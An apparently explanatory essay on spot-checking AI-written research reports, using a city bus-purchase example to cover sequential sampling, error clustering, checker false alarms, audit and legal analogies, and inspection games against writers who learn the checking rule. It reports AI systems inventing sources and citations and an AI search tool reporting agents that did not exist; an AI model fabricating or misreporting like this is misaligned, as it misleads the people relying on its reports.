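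The official could apply this to the two possible bus reports, one with a single false claim and one with seven. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and the official will stop checking once either is at least 90% likely. The table assumes that the checks make no mistakes and that every checked claim passes.

| Clean checks so far | Probability that the report has one false claim, not seven |
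| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 24 | 91% |

The official can stop after 24 clean checks. If the first check fails, the probability of the better case drops to one in eight, and a second failure rules that case out. Bad reports therefore tend to need fewer checks than good ones, which saves work. Dodge and Romig had already used a simpler version, in which an inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Where sampling was most useful, this usually cut inspections by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as half.

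Published sequential plans aren't designed for a single report of 80 claims. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for industrial inspection, recommends its plans for an isolated batch only if the batch is large and well under 10% of it is likely to be defective. The table's figures don't have this problem because they are calculated exactly for 80 claims. But they still depend on the official's choice to compare a report with one error to a report with seven. Telling apart two reports with closer error counts would take more checks.

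With a budget of ten, the official runs out of checks at 70%, before the rule allows a decision either way. Another 14 clean checks would take three and a half hours, which could be worthwhile if the city wants to rely on the whole report, for example by publishing it. If the city only has to decide whether to buy the buses, the official can stop once another check is unlikely to change that decision, even though most of the report remains unchecked.

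## What does one failed check say about the rest of the report?

Suppose the official draws the maintenance claim at random and finds that it rests on an unfair comparison between new electric buses and 12-year-old diesel ones. What the official should then think of the other 79 claims depends on how much errors cluster, or gather in some reports or some parts of one report instead of being spread evenly.

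### Known and unknown error rates

If the official already knows the error rate and the errors are independent, one failed check doesn't change the probability that any other claim is wrong. A system that gets 5% of claims wrong in every report, each for an unrelated reason, still has a 5% chance of being wrong about the next claim. If the official instead knew that exactly seven of the 80 claims were false, finding one would make the others slightly less likely to be false, because six false claims among 79 is 7.6%, down from 8.75%.

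Usually the official doesn't know the error rate, and then a failure is evidence that it is high. Let *m* be the average error rate across all the reports the official might have received, and let *r* be the correlation between errors in the same report. If errors are independent, *r* is 0. If every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong, *r* is 1. For two claims drawn at random from one report, the definition of correlation gives

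P(both are wrong) = *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

Dividing by *m*, the chance that the first claim is wrong, gives

P(the second is wrong, given that the first is) = *m* + *r*(1 − *m*)

If the average error rate is 10% and the correlation between errors is 0.3, one failed check means another claim has a 37% chance of being wrong. With a correlation of 0.02, the chance is only 12%.

A pass changes the official's estimate less than a failure does. If the first claim passes, the chance that the second is wrong is *m*(1 − *r*), which is 7% when *r* is 0.3. That is a drop of three percentage points, compared with a rise of 27 after a failure, so one failure can outweigh several passes when errors are rare.

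### Careful and careless reports

A simple model shows where such a correlation could come from. Suppose careful reports have 2% of their claims wrong and careless ones have 30%, and the official thinks a report is four times as likely to be careful as careless. The expected error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If one random check fails,

P(careless) = (0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.79

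The expected error rate for the remaining claims rises to about 24%, or roughly 19 of the 79.

The failure is weaker evidence of carelessness if the official picked the claim because it looked risky. Suppose claims like it fail 20% of the time in careful reports and 40% in careless ones. Such a claim is only twice as likely to fail in a careless report as in a careful one, compared with 15 times as likely for a random claim. The probability of carelessness then rises from 0.20 to only 0.33, and the expected error rate to about 11%.

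The official also has to count the checks that passed. The table shows what ten random checks would imply in this model.

| Failures in ten random checks | Probability that the report is careless | Expected error rate of the other claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | 79% | 24% |
| 3 | 99% | 30% |

One failure among ten checks leaves the official slightly more confident in the report than before any checks, because nine passes would be unusual for a careless report. Each pass makes carelessness a little less likely, and about eight passes cancel out one failure. The official's confidence changes so sharply between one failure and two because the model includes no error rates between 2% and 30%. Error rates in real reports vary more gradually, so the official needs to know how much they vary.

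### Published cases

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI agents. KPMG withdrew it after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said the report's claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, had examined the report and found fabrications and mangled citations throughout, according to Sherman (2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*).

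InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) describes a report in which only 5 of 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 altered real names or titles and added invented details, and 12 were too vague to check. About half of the report's claims were false or attributed to the wrong company. For instance, it said Emirates had a chatbot that could change bookings by itself, but the product was a 2023 mobile assistant that couldn't. InternetUA attributes the errors to an AI search tool that interpreted its task too literally and reported AI agents where none existed. A reader who had caught the mistake about Emirates would have been right to doubt the report's claims about UBS, since the same search had probably produced both.

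Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, had a milder outcome. The firm issued a corrected version with the same recommendations and refunded part of its fee, about A$98,000 according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Neither case shows how often one false claim comes with many others, because reports with only one false claim rarely make the news.

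Counts of fabricated citations in academic papers avoid that problem because the researchers searched whole collections. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) gives the figures for computing education. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the audit in *The Lancet* that produced the figures for biomedicine.

| Collection | Fabricated citations | Papers containing them | Average per affected paper |
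| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference | 100 | 53 | 1.9 |
| Computing education, 2025 and early 2026 | 30 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Biomedicine, 2023 to early 2026 | 4,046 | 2,810 | 1.4 |

Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, 49 had one or two fabricated citations, and the other four had between 4 and 13. At least eight of the 14 computing education papers had only one fabricated citation, and one had seven. So a reader who finds one fabricated citation in such a paper will usually find at most one more.

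Even so, the errors cluster much more than they would by chance. GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and found 100 fabrications in 53 of them. If the fabrications had been spread at random, about 99 papers would have contained at least one. In biomedicine, roughly one in 24,000 of the references that the auditors could verify was fabricated. In a paper with about 39 such references, the average for that collection, finding one fabrication raises the chance that any other reference is fabricated to at least 1%. That is more than 200 times the usual rate, but most of the other references are probably still real. In the formula above, a 1% chance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

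These counts are a weak guide to the bus report, though, because the papers are mostly human-written and may have used AI only for a few references. The counts also cover invented citations but not false claims. The researchers missed some fabrications, too. Denny and colleagues describe their count as a conservative lower bound, and the biomedical audit verified only references with a standard identifier. If the affected papers contain undetected fabrications, the clustering is stronger than it looks.

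### Reports written entirely by AI

The best evidence on how errors cluster in AI-written reports comes from the investment memos studied by Luo and colleagues. If errors were independent, a memo with *n* claims would contain at least one claim contradicted by company filings with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of all claims contradicted. The table compares that prediction with the actual share of memos containing a contradicted claim.

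| Agent | Claims contradicted | Memos affected if errors were independent | Memos actually affected | Implied correlation | Chance another claim is contradicted, given that one is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.8% | 68% | 37% | 0.06 | 8% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.3% | 47% | 41% | 0.01 | 2.3% |
| Qwen (qwen3.8-flash) | 1.2% | 47% | 41% | 0.008 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 1.2% | 43% | 40% | 0.005 | 1.6% |

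The last two columns are rough estimates from a beta-binomial model, which gives each memo its own error rate. Codex's errors clustered in the same memos much more than the other agents' errors did. Its memos with at least one contradicted claim had three on average, and 25 of its 360 memos had six or more. No other agent had more than one memo with that many. But even in a Codex memo with one known error, about 92% of the other claims would not be contradicted.

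Some of Codex's errors cluster because it repeats the same false statement. In a memo about the retailer Home Depot, seven of the 47 claims were contradicted. In five of those, Codex wrote that the company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had, and three of the five were the same statement about comparable sales, repeated in different sections. Codex made 132 false claims of nondisclosure across its memos, whereas Qwen made two and the other agents none. A reader who finds such an error can search the memo for the same words to find any copies.

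Two smaller studies differ on whether errors cluster in particular reports or answers. In *DealsFlow*, reviewers made 29 corrections to 20 reports. The corrections touched 14 reports, and random placement would have touched about 15, so those errors show almost no clustering. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) asked three AI tools questions about a set of documents and found errors in 12 of 40 answers, but those 12 typically contained several. Both samples are small, and the answers in the second study were much shorter than a research report.

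A reader learns more from a failed check if they don't know which system wrote the report, because error rates differ between systems. If the bus report were equally likely to come from Manus, with its 4% error rate in DeepResearchEval, or from Perplexity, with 15%, a failed random check would raise the expected error rate from 9.5% to 12.7%. The increase is small because even Perplexity was right most of the time. For one failure to raise the estimate as much as it did in the two-type model, some reports must be far worse than others, as KPMG's was. Differences in how people use the systems could cause that, for instance if only some clients open the important sources before publication.

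Errors may also cluster in one part of a report. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier findings that error rates often rise toward the end of a generated text as mistakes accumulate. If separate agents wrote the sections of the bus report, as they do in LongCat's system, a bad search by one agent could affect only that agent's section. The official therefore has more reason to doubt the claims around the failed one than those in other sections.

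### Which failures reveal most?

A failure reveals more about the report if the process behind it could have produced other errors too.

| Failure | Example in the bus report | Likely cause | Other claims in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | The transit agency never published the cited study | The model filled a gap, and nobody opened the source | Anything that rests on an unopened source |
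| Misread source | The 30% winter loss applies only to the coldest week | The system dropped a condition when it summarised | Claims from the same study, and similar comparisons |
| Outdated figure | The $120,000 subsidy was last year's | The search found an old page | Other prices, rules and deadlines |
| Slip | $120,000 becomes $210,000 | A copying mistake | Repeats of the figure and sums that use it |

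An invented source is generally the most informative failure, because the system made it up and no person or program caught it, although the check is easy. Suppose invented sources are 50 times as common in careless reports as in careful ones, while slips are only twice as common. If the official starts with a 20% chance that the report is careless, finding an invented source would raise that to 93%, while finding a slip would raise it to 33%. Those ratios are guesses, but they show why the official shouldn't treat all failures alike.

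The ranking depends on which system wrote the report. At the rates Rao and colleagues measured, a typical report from Google's research agent would have contained about 15 invented web addresses, so finding one would have been only weak evidence that the report was worse than normal. For a system that tests its links before finishing, one invented address would be much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong.

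A false reference may also be copied from an earlier paper or contain some real details. Ansari traced one fabricated NeurIPS reference to an earlier preprint with the same false entry, which the writer or their model may have copied. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues found, 17 combined a real title with wrong authors or other false information, and the other 13 appeared to be entirely invented. If the bus report names the wrong author for a real study that contains the 30% figure, the citation is wrong, but the official hasn't shown that the claim about winter range is false.

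A misread source justifies a wider search of the report, even though such errors are common. In DeepFact's reports, the errors included results attributed to the wrong experimental setup and global trends applied to one region without evidence. Masimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical answers. Of 59 confirmed errors, two-thirds concerned a numerical threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only about 10% were fabricated attributions. Because careful and careless reports probably both contain misreadings, finding one does little to help the official tell which type they have. It does help them decide where to look next, since a system that dropped one qualification from a study may have dropped others.

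An outdated figure casts doubt on fewer other claims. If the search returned last year's subsidy page, the application deadline from that page is probably out of date too, but the physics of batteries in cold weather isn't. A slip usually casts doubt on the fewest, if the official can confirm that it is a slip. A single wrong digit beside several correct uses of the same figure is convincing evidence of one. An unexplained wrong number may instead be a real value from the wrong table, like most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced. Even among the few with no source in the agents' files, some came from earlier publications and others seemed to be calculations that the agent never saved.

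### The checker may be wrong

A failed check can be the checker's mistake, and this is more likely when true errors are rare. Suppose the official detects 60% of false claims and wrongly fails 5% of true ones. With the average error rate of 7.6% from the two-type model, a failure is then about equally likely to be a real error or a false alarm:

(0.076 × 0.6) ÷ (0.076 × 0.6 + 0.924 × 0.05) ≈ 0.50

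An unconfirmed failure therefore raises the probability of a careless report from 20% to 47%, well short of the 79% for a confirmed one.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used a program to flag conference-paper references that it couldn't match to a database, then searched for those references by hand.

| References flagged in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
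| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

A single flag was usually a false alarm, often because the program had misread the page or its databases were incomplete. Several flags in the same paper were much more reliable, since such mistakes rarely occur in a row. But that reasoning fails if the same fault in the checker affects every claim, as when the program can't read a scanned reference list.

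Better tools also raise false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 sound ones, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 of their 464 suspicious references as fabricated.

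A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, according to Rao and colleagues. An archived copy can show within a minute that a page existed. A missing copy is weaker evidence that the source was invented, because web archives don't save every page.

The checker may also consult a different edition of the right source. Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 warnings from an automated checker and found that 37 came from mismatches between versions of a guideline. The official could make the same mistake by comparing the report's subsidy with the rules for another financial year. Repeating the check in a different way helps. Items that drew a warning under all four of the researchers' search methods were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items that drew a warning under only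 one. Even four warnings left a lot of doubt, probably because all four methods used the same checking model.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts have dealt with a version of this question for centuries. Under the strong form of the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), a jury that catches a witness in one falsehood must reject the rest of the testimony.

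Most modern courts have rejected or weakened that form. American judges who use the maxim generally tell jurors that they may, but need not, disbelieve the rest of the testimony, and limit the maxim to deliberate falsehoods about something important. In California criminal trials, judges using the standard instruction also tell jurors that they can accept the parts they believe and ignore the rest, and remind them that honest people make mistakes. India's Supreme Court held in 1957 that the maxim is only a rule of caution. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), an American asylum case, Judge Richard Posner called it discredited, partly because honest witnesses often misspeak or exaggerate.

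These limits make sense in terms of clustering. A witness who lies about one important matter has shown a willingness to lie, which could affect everything else they say, while misremembering a date shows much less. The official can't easily tell whether an AI system's false claim was deliberate, and only needs to know whether whatever produced it also produced the other claims. In this respect, an invented source that nobody opened is closer to the lie, and a miscopied digit is closer to the misremembered date.

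In *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), another American asylum case, the court allowed one false document to cast doubt on an applicant's other evidence, but only where nothing independent supported that evidence. Similarly, if the official has already confirmed the battery warranty with the manufacturer, a false claim about maintenance gives no reason to doubt the warranty. The failed check should lower trust only in claims that the official was accepting because they were in the report.

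### How auditors treat an error they find

When auditors find a misstatement in a sample, both the PCAOB's rules and ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, require them to project it, which means estimating how much misstatement the whole population contains. Suppose the official checks ten of the 80 claims at random and one, the maintenance figure, fails. The projection is eight false claims in the report, so correcting that figure leaves an estimated seven. The projection is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 34 false claims in total.

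ISA 530 allows an auditor to leave an error out of the projection as a one-off, but treats such anomalies as extremely rare. The auditor has to do further work and reach a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population. A plausible explanation isn't enough. If the official thinks the subsidy is wrong only because the programme changed its rules on the day the system wrote the report, the official should confirm the date of the change and check the other claims about the programme before setting the error aside.

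The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of a misstatement as well as its size. They should ask, for example, whether it came from carelessness or a misunderstanding, and what it implies for other parts of the audit. Evidence of fraud calls for a broader response than an ordinary error. An official can likewise start with a projection and adjust it for the kind of failure. They might lower the estimate if the failure was a slip with a proven cause, and would be justified in raising it if the report invented a study.

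### What to do after a failure

The official should first confirm the failure by reopening the source, checking that it is the right edition, and comparing its period, unit and scope with the claim's. For an important claim, a colleague or a different AI model can repeat the check without seeing the first verdict. In the maintenance example, the official can confirm or rule out the failure by reading the study's description of the two fleets.

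The official should next check claims that share a source or a method with the failed one, starting with the figures for winter range, electricity use and battery life from the same transit agency's study. Other comparisons between electric and diesel buses also need checking, because the system may have mismatched old and new vehicles there too. A text search can find places where the report repeats the $7,000 maintenance saving or uses it in a total. The official is choosing these claims because they are more likely to be wrong, so the results shouldn't be used to estimate the report's overall error rate.

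The official needs more random checks to learn about the rest of the report. The two-type model gives an idea of what ten more could show. It starts from the 79% probability of carelessness after a confirmed failure on the first random claim checked.

| Failures in ten further random checks | Probability that the report is careless | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% | Repair the known errors |
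| 1 | 73% | Check more, or rely only on verified claims |
| 2 | 98% | Reject the report as evidence |

If several of the official's random checks had passed before one failed, the probabilities would be lower. Ten more checks are worthwhile only if the official needs to rely on unchecked claims, not just on the few that the purchase depends on.

Repairing the report is reasonable when the official knows what caused the error and can find every claim it affected. For example, if a fair comparison of new buses halves the maintenance saving, the recommendation still stands as long as the other figures are correct. The official should correct the figure wherever it appears, redo the calculations that use it, and note which claims have since passed a check. Deloitte took this approach when it corrected its report, although replacing false references doesn't by itself show that the conclusions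 were sound.

Rejecting the report makes more sense when failures keep appearing in unrelated parts of it, or when an important source turns out to be invented and nobody can explain how it got there. The official then no longer treats a claim as evidence just because it appears in the report. In the two-type model, 70% of the claims in even a careless report are correct, so the official can still use it to find sources to read and questions to ask suppliers.

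The official still needs to check the report after the same system fixes or replaces it. The system may correct the claim that failed but leave others that are wrong for the same reason, or it may introduce new errors. A claim's earlier pass still counts if the claim and its evidence are unchanged. The official needs to draw a new random sample from everything else.

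## Do spot-checks still work when the writer knows how claims are chosen?

If the city commissions a report from the same consultancy every month, the consultants will learn how the official chooses claims to check. They may read the rule in the contract, or work it out from the mistakes nobody mentions. How much this matters depends on whether they learn only the rule or also which claims are drawn.

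Suppose a reviewer checks ten of a report's 80 claims. If the reviewer picks them at random after delivery, a writer who knows this rule still knows only that each claim has a one in eight chance of being checked. If the rule is to check the ten headline figures, the writer can take care over those ten and neglect the other 70.

Random selection therefore still works when the writer knows about it, provided that the draw really is random and happens after the writer can no longer change the report. Unlike a random number generator, an official who picks ten claims by eye may favour the first few pages or the roundest numbers, and a consultancy could work out that pattern from a few months of reports.

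### When is it better to announce the checks?

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) shows that keeping the draw secret is not always better than announcing it. Its main example is a town deciding whether to tell drivers where the police are, but the same reasoning applies to deciding whether to tell a writer which claims will be checked.

Let *V* be what the writer saves by skipping the work on one claim, and *K* the penalty for each skipped claim that the official catches. If the official secretly picks ten of the 80 claims at random to check, the expected penalty for skipping a claim is *K* × 10/80, or *K*/8. The writer therefore does better by taking care only if *K* is more than eight times *V*. Because every claim in this model is alike, the writer takes care over all of them or none.

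If the official announces the ten claims in advance, a writer who skips any of them is certain to receive the penalty. Taking care over those ten is worthwhile as long as *K* is greater than *V*. The other 70 claims carry no risk, so the writer skips them all.

| Penalty for each skipped claim caught | Claims researched properly if the ten checks are secret | If the official announces them |
| --- | --- | --- |
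| Less than *V* | 0 | 0 |
| Between *V* and 8*V* | 0 | 10 |
| More than 8*V* | 80 | 10 |

Suppose skipping a claim saves the consultancy $50. Secret checks would deter it from skipping any claims if the penalty were $500, but not if it were $200. In the second case, announcing which ten claims will be checked would at least deter it from skipping those.

At $200, a better option is to announce a pool of claims and keep the draw within it secret. If the official promises to draw the ten checks from 39 named claims, skipping one costs the consultancy 10/39 × $200 on average, or about $51. This is slightly more than the $50 saved, so the consultancy researches all 39. Lazear's example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway over a holiday weekend in 2004. The official could name the claims about costs,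 winter range and the subsidy, and accept that the report's history of the city's buses might be unreliable.

More checks, a larger penalty or a smaller saving would all help deter carelessness. Lazear's formula for the smallest number of secret checks needed is *VZ*/*K*, where *Z* is the number of claims. At a penalty of $200, the official would need 20 checks. If the city paid the consultancy separately for opening and reading sources, so that skipping a claim saved only $20, ten would be enough.

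Announcing the checks also changes what the official can learn from them. Lazear points out that a tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping its targets secret, because cheats then pay fines. The official faces a similar choice. If the consultancy is careless throughout, ten secret checks will probably reveal it, but ten announced checks will all pass and the official will learn nothing about the other 70 claims.

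### What the factor of eight assumes

The model assumes that the writer knows the odds and weighs them correctly, that every claim takes the same effort to research, and that a check always exposes skipped work. The last assumption is the most optimistic, because a language model that skips the research and answers from memory will often be right. Suppose such answers are wrong 20% of the time, and the official notices 60% of the wrong ones when checking. Skipping a claim then leads to a penalty only 1.5% of the time (1/8 × 0.2 × 0.6), so the penalty has to exceed about 67 times the saving. The official can bring that multiple back towards eight by requiring a source passage for every claim and failing any claim that lacks one, even if the claim is true.

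Lazear's penalties also add up, so a writer who is caught twice pays twice. The city, however, can cancel a contract only once. After skipping a few claims, the consultancy adds little to its risk by skipping more, so it will do best by skipping either none or all of them. If it skips all 80, it saves $4,000 and the first check exposes it. Secret checks then deter it only if the contract is worth more than $4,000, which is 80 times the saving on one claim. Deducting part of the fee for each failed check avoids this all-or-nothing incentive, although the total at stake is the same if the consultancy skips every claim.

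Some claims also take more effort to get right than others. In one of Lazear's numerical examples, a test has ten questions on a syllabus of 100 items. Learning an item takes effort valued between 0 and 1, and failing a question carries a penalty of 0.5 on the same scale. If most items are hard to learn, his formulas imply that students learn 2.5 items on average when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when the teacher doesn't. If most items are easy, students learn 7.5 with an announcement and 9.75 without. Similarly, a small risk of a check is enough to make a consultancy look up today's diesel price, but not to make it telephone six cities about repair costs.

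This incentive applies to the people at the consultancy, who decide how many searches to pay for and whether anyone opens the sources. Whether training can give a model a similar one is a separate question.

### Why neither side settles on a predictable choice

Lazear takes the number of checks as given. In practice, the official may stop if checking seems a waste of time, and the consultancy may expect that. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

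Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard version with police and criminals. Applied to a single claim, it has four quantities:

- *g*, what the writer gains by skipping the work
- *p*, the penalty if the official checks a skipped claim
- *k*, what a check costs the official
- *r*, what catching a skipped claim is worth to the official

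The penalty for being caught is larger than the writer's gain from skipping care, and catching a careless writer is worth more to the official than the effort of checking. If the official always checks, the writer always takes care. The checks then find nothing, so the official would do better to stop. Once the official stops, the writer stops taking care, which makes checking worthwhile again. If either side acts predictably, the other can exploit it, and the first side then wants to change.

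In the only stable outcome, each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. If the writer skips the work with probability *x*, the official gains *xr* − *k* on average from a check, so the official is indifferent between checking and not checking when *x* = *k*/*r*. If the official checks with probability *y*, the writer gains *g* − *yp* on average from skipping, so the writer is indifferent between skipping the work and doing it when *y* = *g*/*p*.

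Suppose the writer gains $50 by skipping and risks a $500 penalty. Each check costs the official $15, and a catch is worth $300 to the official. The official then checks 10% of the time, and the writer skips 5% of the time. If the city doubles the penalty to $1,000, the official checks only 5% of the time, but the writer still skips 5% of the time.

A larger penalty makes the writer more careful only while the official keeps checking at the old rate. A more careful writer gives the official less reason to check, so the official checks less often until skipping is worthwhile again. The penalty doesn't affect how often the writer has to skip for a $15 check to be worth making. Cheaper checks do reduce carelessness in this game. If a check cost $7.50, the writer would skip only 2.5% of the time.

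*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspections that sometimes miss a violation. If the official notices skipped work only 60% of the time, the rate of checking in the example rises from 10% to about 17%, and the rate of skipping rises from 5% to about 8%.

Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the result that penalties never matter. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers is doing better. In most of their simulations, crime tended to disappear when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and middling penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. These simulations are a reason to doubt the result for large populations that learn by imitation, but one city dealing with one consultancy is closer to the standard game.

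### Committing to a checking rate

The official can avoid the standard result by making a binding promise about how often to check. If the official in the example commits to an 11% chance, skipping a claim gains the writer $50 but costs $55 on average. Skipping therefore falls from 5% to zero, although the official checks barely more often than before. A larger penalty now helps too, because at $1,000 the official can get the same result by committing to check only 5.5% of the time.

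In *Inspection games*, a survey covering arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this advantage leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, Von Stengel (2014) proves a version for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. An inspector who can commit uses the same random schedule as one who can't, but the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector ends up better off.

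The promise to check is hard to keep because, if it works, the official will keep finding nothing and be tempted to spend the time on something else. The consultancy has to believe that the checks will continue anyway. To reassure it, the city could write the checking rate into the contract, have someone outside the department draw the claims to check, and publish the number of checks made each month.

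A fixed number of audits can also run out. Suppose the city can afford three thorough audits a year for its 12 monthly reports. If the consultancy keeps count, it knows after the third that it is safe until January. When the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from getting away with it, von Stengel's formula gives a 22% chance of auditing the first report, slightly below the 25% from an even spread. With two reports and one audit left, the chance of auditing the next report is one in three instead of one in two. The chances are lower because an audit already used can't deter anyone later. A simpler method is to give each report a one in four chance of an audit, regardless of earlier audits. The consultancy then always faces a possible audit, though the number of audits will vary from year to year.

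In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that takes reports from many people, such as benefit applicants who state how much they own, and commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible answer. In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited. If the agency audits claims for the higher payment with probability *p*, someone in the lower group gets 2 − 4*p* on average by lying and 1 by being honest, so the two are equal when *p* is 25%.

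Everyone in the lower group lies until the checking rate reaches 25%, and everyone tells the truth once it exceeds 25%. At exactly 25%, any mixture is possible, and Das and colleagues assume the one worst for the agency. On their scale, the agency's result jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9 as the rate passes the threshold. An official who has to guess what the consultancy gains by skipping should therefore set the rate somewhat too high, because a few unnecessary checks do little harm, whereas a rate slightly below the threshold may deter nobody.

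The paper also proves that larger penalties can only help an agency that commits to its audit rates in advance, since it can reduce its audits in proportion and keep the same deterrent. Under a condition on how penalties grow with payments, an agency that sets its rates after seeing everyone's answers does no better than one that commits. If the budget is too small to reach the threshold, everybody may claim the highest payment, and the agency should then spend all its audits on those claims.

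### Different claims need different checking rates

The threshold applies to each claim separately. To deter the writer from faking a claim, the chance of checking that claim has to be greater than the writer's gain from faking it, divided by the penalty. The table applies this to the bus report, with a penalty of $500 for each faked claim the official catches.

| Type of claim | Number | Gain from skipping one | Chance of a check needed | Checks needed on average |
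| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline figures from price lists | 10 | $25 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary claims | 50 | $50 | 10% | 5 |
| Hard-to-source claims | 20 | $100 | 20% | 4 |

The total is 9.5 checks, so a budget of ten is just enough to set every rate slightly above its threshold. The claims that take the most work get the highest rate, because the writer gains the most by guessing at them, but the ranking rule described earlier moves those claims down the list.

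A list based purely on importance is a much weaker deterrent. If the official always checks the ten headline figures, each is checked at 20 times the rate it needs, and the other 70 claims are never checked. A consultancy that knows the list would research those ten and guess the rest, including the maintenance figures behind the predicted saving. All ten checks could then pass every month even though most of the report's claims were guesses.

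The official still needs to be sure about the battery and the subsidy. Suppose both claims are hard to source and the official always checks them. That leaves eight checks for the other 78 claims, but at a penalty of $500 those claims need 9.1 checks. Raising the penalty to $600 lowers that to 7.6. The official could instead leave some minor claims out of the draw and treat them as unreliable.

Deterrence weakens quickly as more of the checks are targeted. With seven targeted checks and three random ones, as in an earlier example, each of the remaining 73 claims has about a 4% chance of being checked. The penalty then has to exceed 24 times the saving, compared with eight times when all ten checks are random.

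For a few claims, the writer may gain far more than the research would cost. If the consultancy hopes to sell the city charging equipment, an optimistic battery life might be worth $5,000 to it. A $500 penalty can't deter that at any checking rate, because the penalty is smaller than the gain even if the official always catches the claim. But if the official always checks the claim and corrects any false figure the check exposes before the city decides, the consultancy can't profit from that figure.

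### Evidence from fish markets and schools

The best field evidence comes from Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a randomised trial they arranged with the national fisheries service in 2015, covering 106 groups of vendors who move together between street markets during the week. They assigned 83 groups to inspections, with illegal sales punished by a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings for an average vendor. They also varied how often inspectors came and whether their schedule was predictable. Researchers posing as shoppers then made about 900 visits to stalls to try to buy hake.

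| Type of inspection | Groups | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable | 44 | −19.2 percentage points |
| Predictable | 39 | −6.0 points |
| Once a week | 49 | −16.2 points |
| More than once a week | 34 | −7.0 points |

These effects are relative to groups that received neither inspections nor the trial's information campaign. The effect of predictable inspections was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). But the difference between more and less frequent inspections could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.28), so the trial doesn't show that checking more often backfires.

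The vendors adapted in two ways. Some moved their illegal sales to the markets and weekdays that inspectors didn't visit, much as a writer might neglect claims outside the official's list. The researchers treat the evidence for this shift as secondary because they didn't randomise which market the inspectors visited. Other vendors learned to hide the hake, or to put it on ice and say they had caught it in August, before the ban. Inspectors seldom fined anyone who said so. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were either hiding it or claiming it was caught in August.

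A consultancy could learn, in the same way, that the official accepts any figure that appears somewhere in the cited source. Choosing claims at random doesn't protect against a writer who knows this, because they can fake every claim in a form that passes. The official can vary the method as well as the claims, for example by sometimes looking for the number in the source and sometimes checking which buses it describes. It also helps to say as little as possible about checks that passed. Vendors could watch the inspectors at work, but the consultancy only needs to hear about the claims that failed.

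Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute the frequency result to vendors having more chances to learn when inspectors visited more often. In their simulations, frequent inspections work better than infrequent ones at first, then worse for a while, then better again in the long run, when vendors have nothing more to discover. The trial covered a single month, so it couldn't test the long-run result.

They also cite two cases in which people adapted to checks on one part of their behaviour. When Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenue, the firms declared higher costs and paid about the same tax. A scheme to penalise absent nurses worked at first but had stopped working within 18 months because health officials undermined it. An official who checks only the purchase price should expect errors to move to the running costs, much as in Ecuador.

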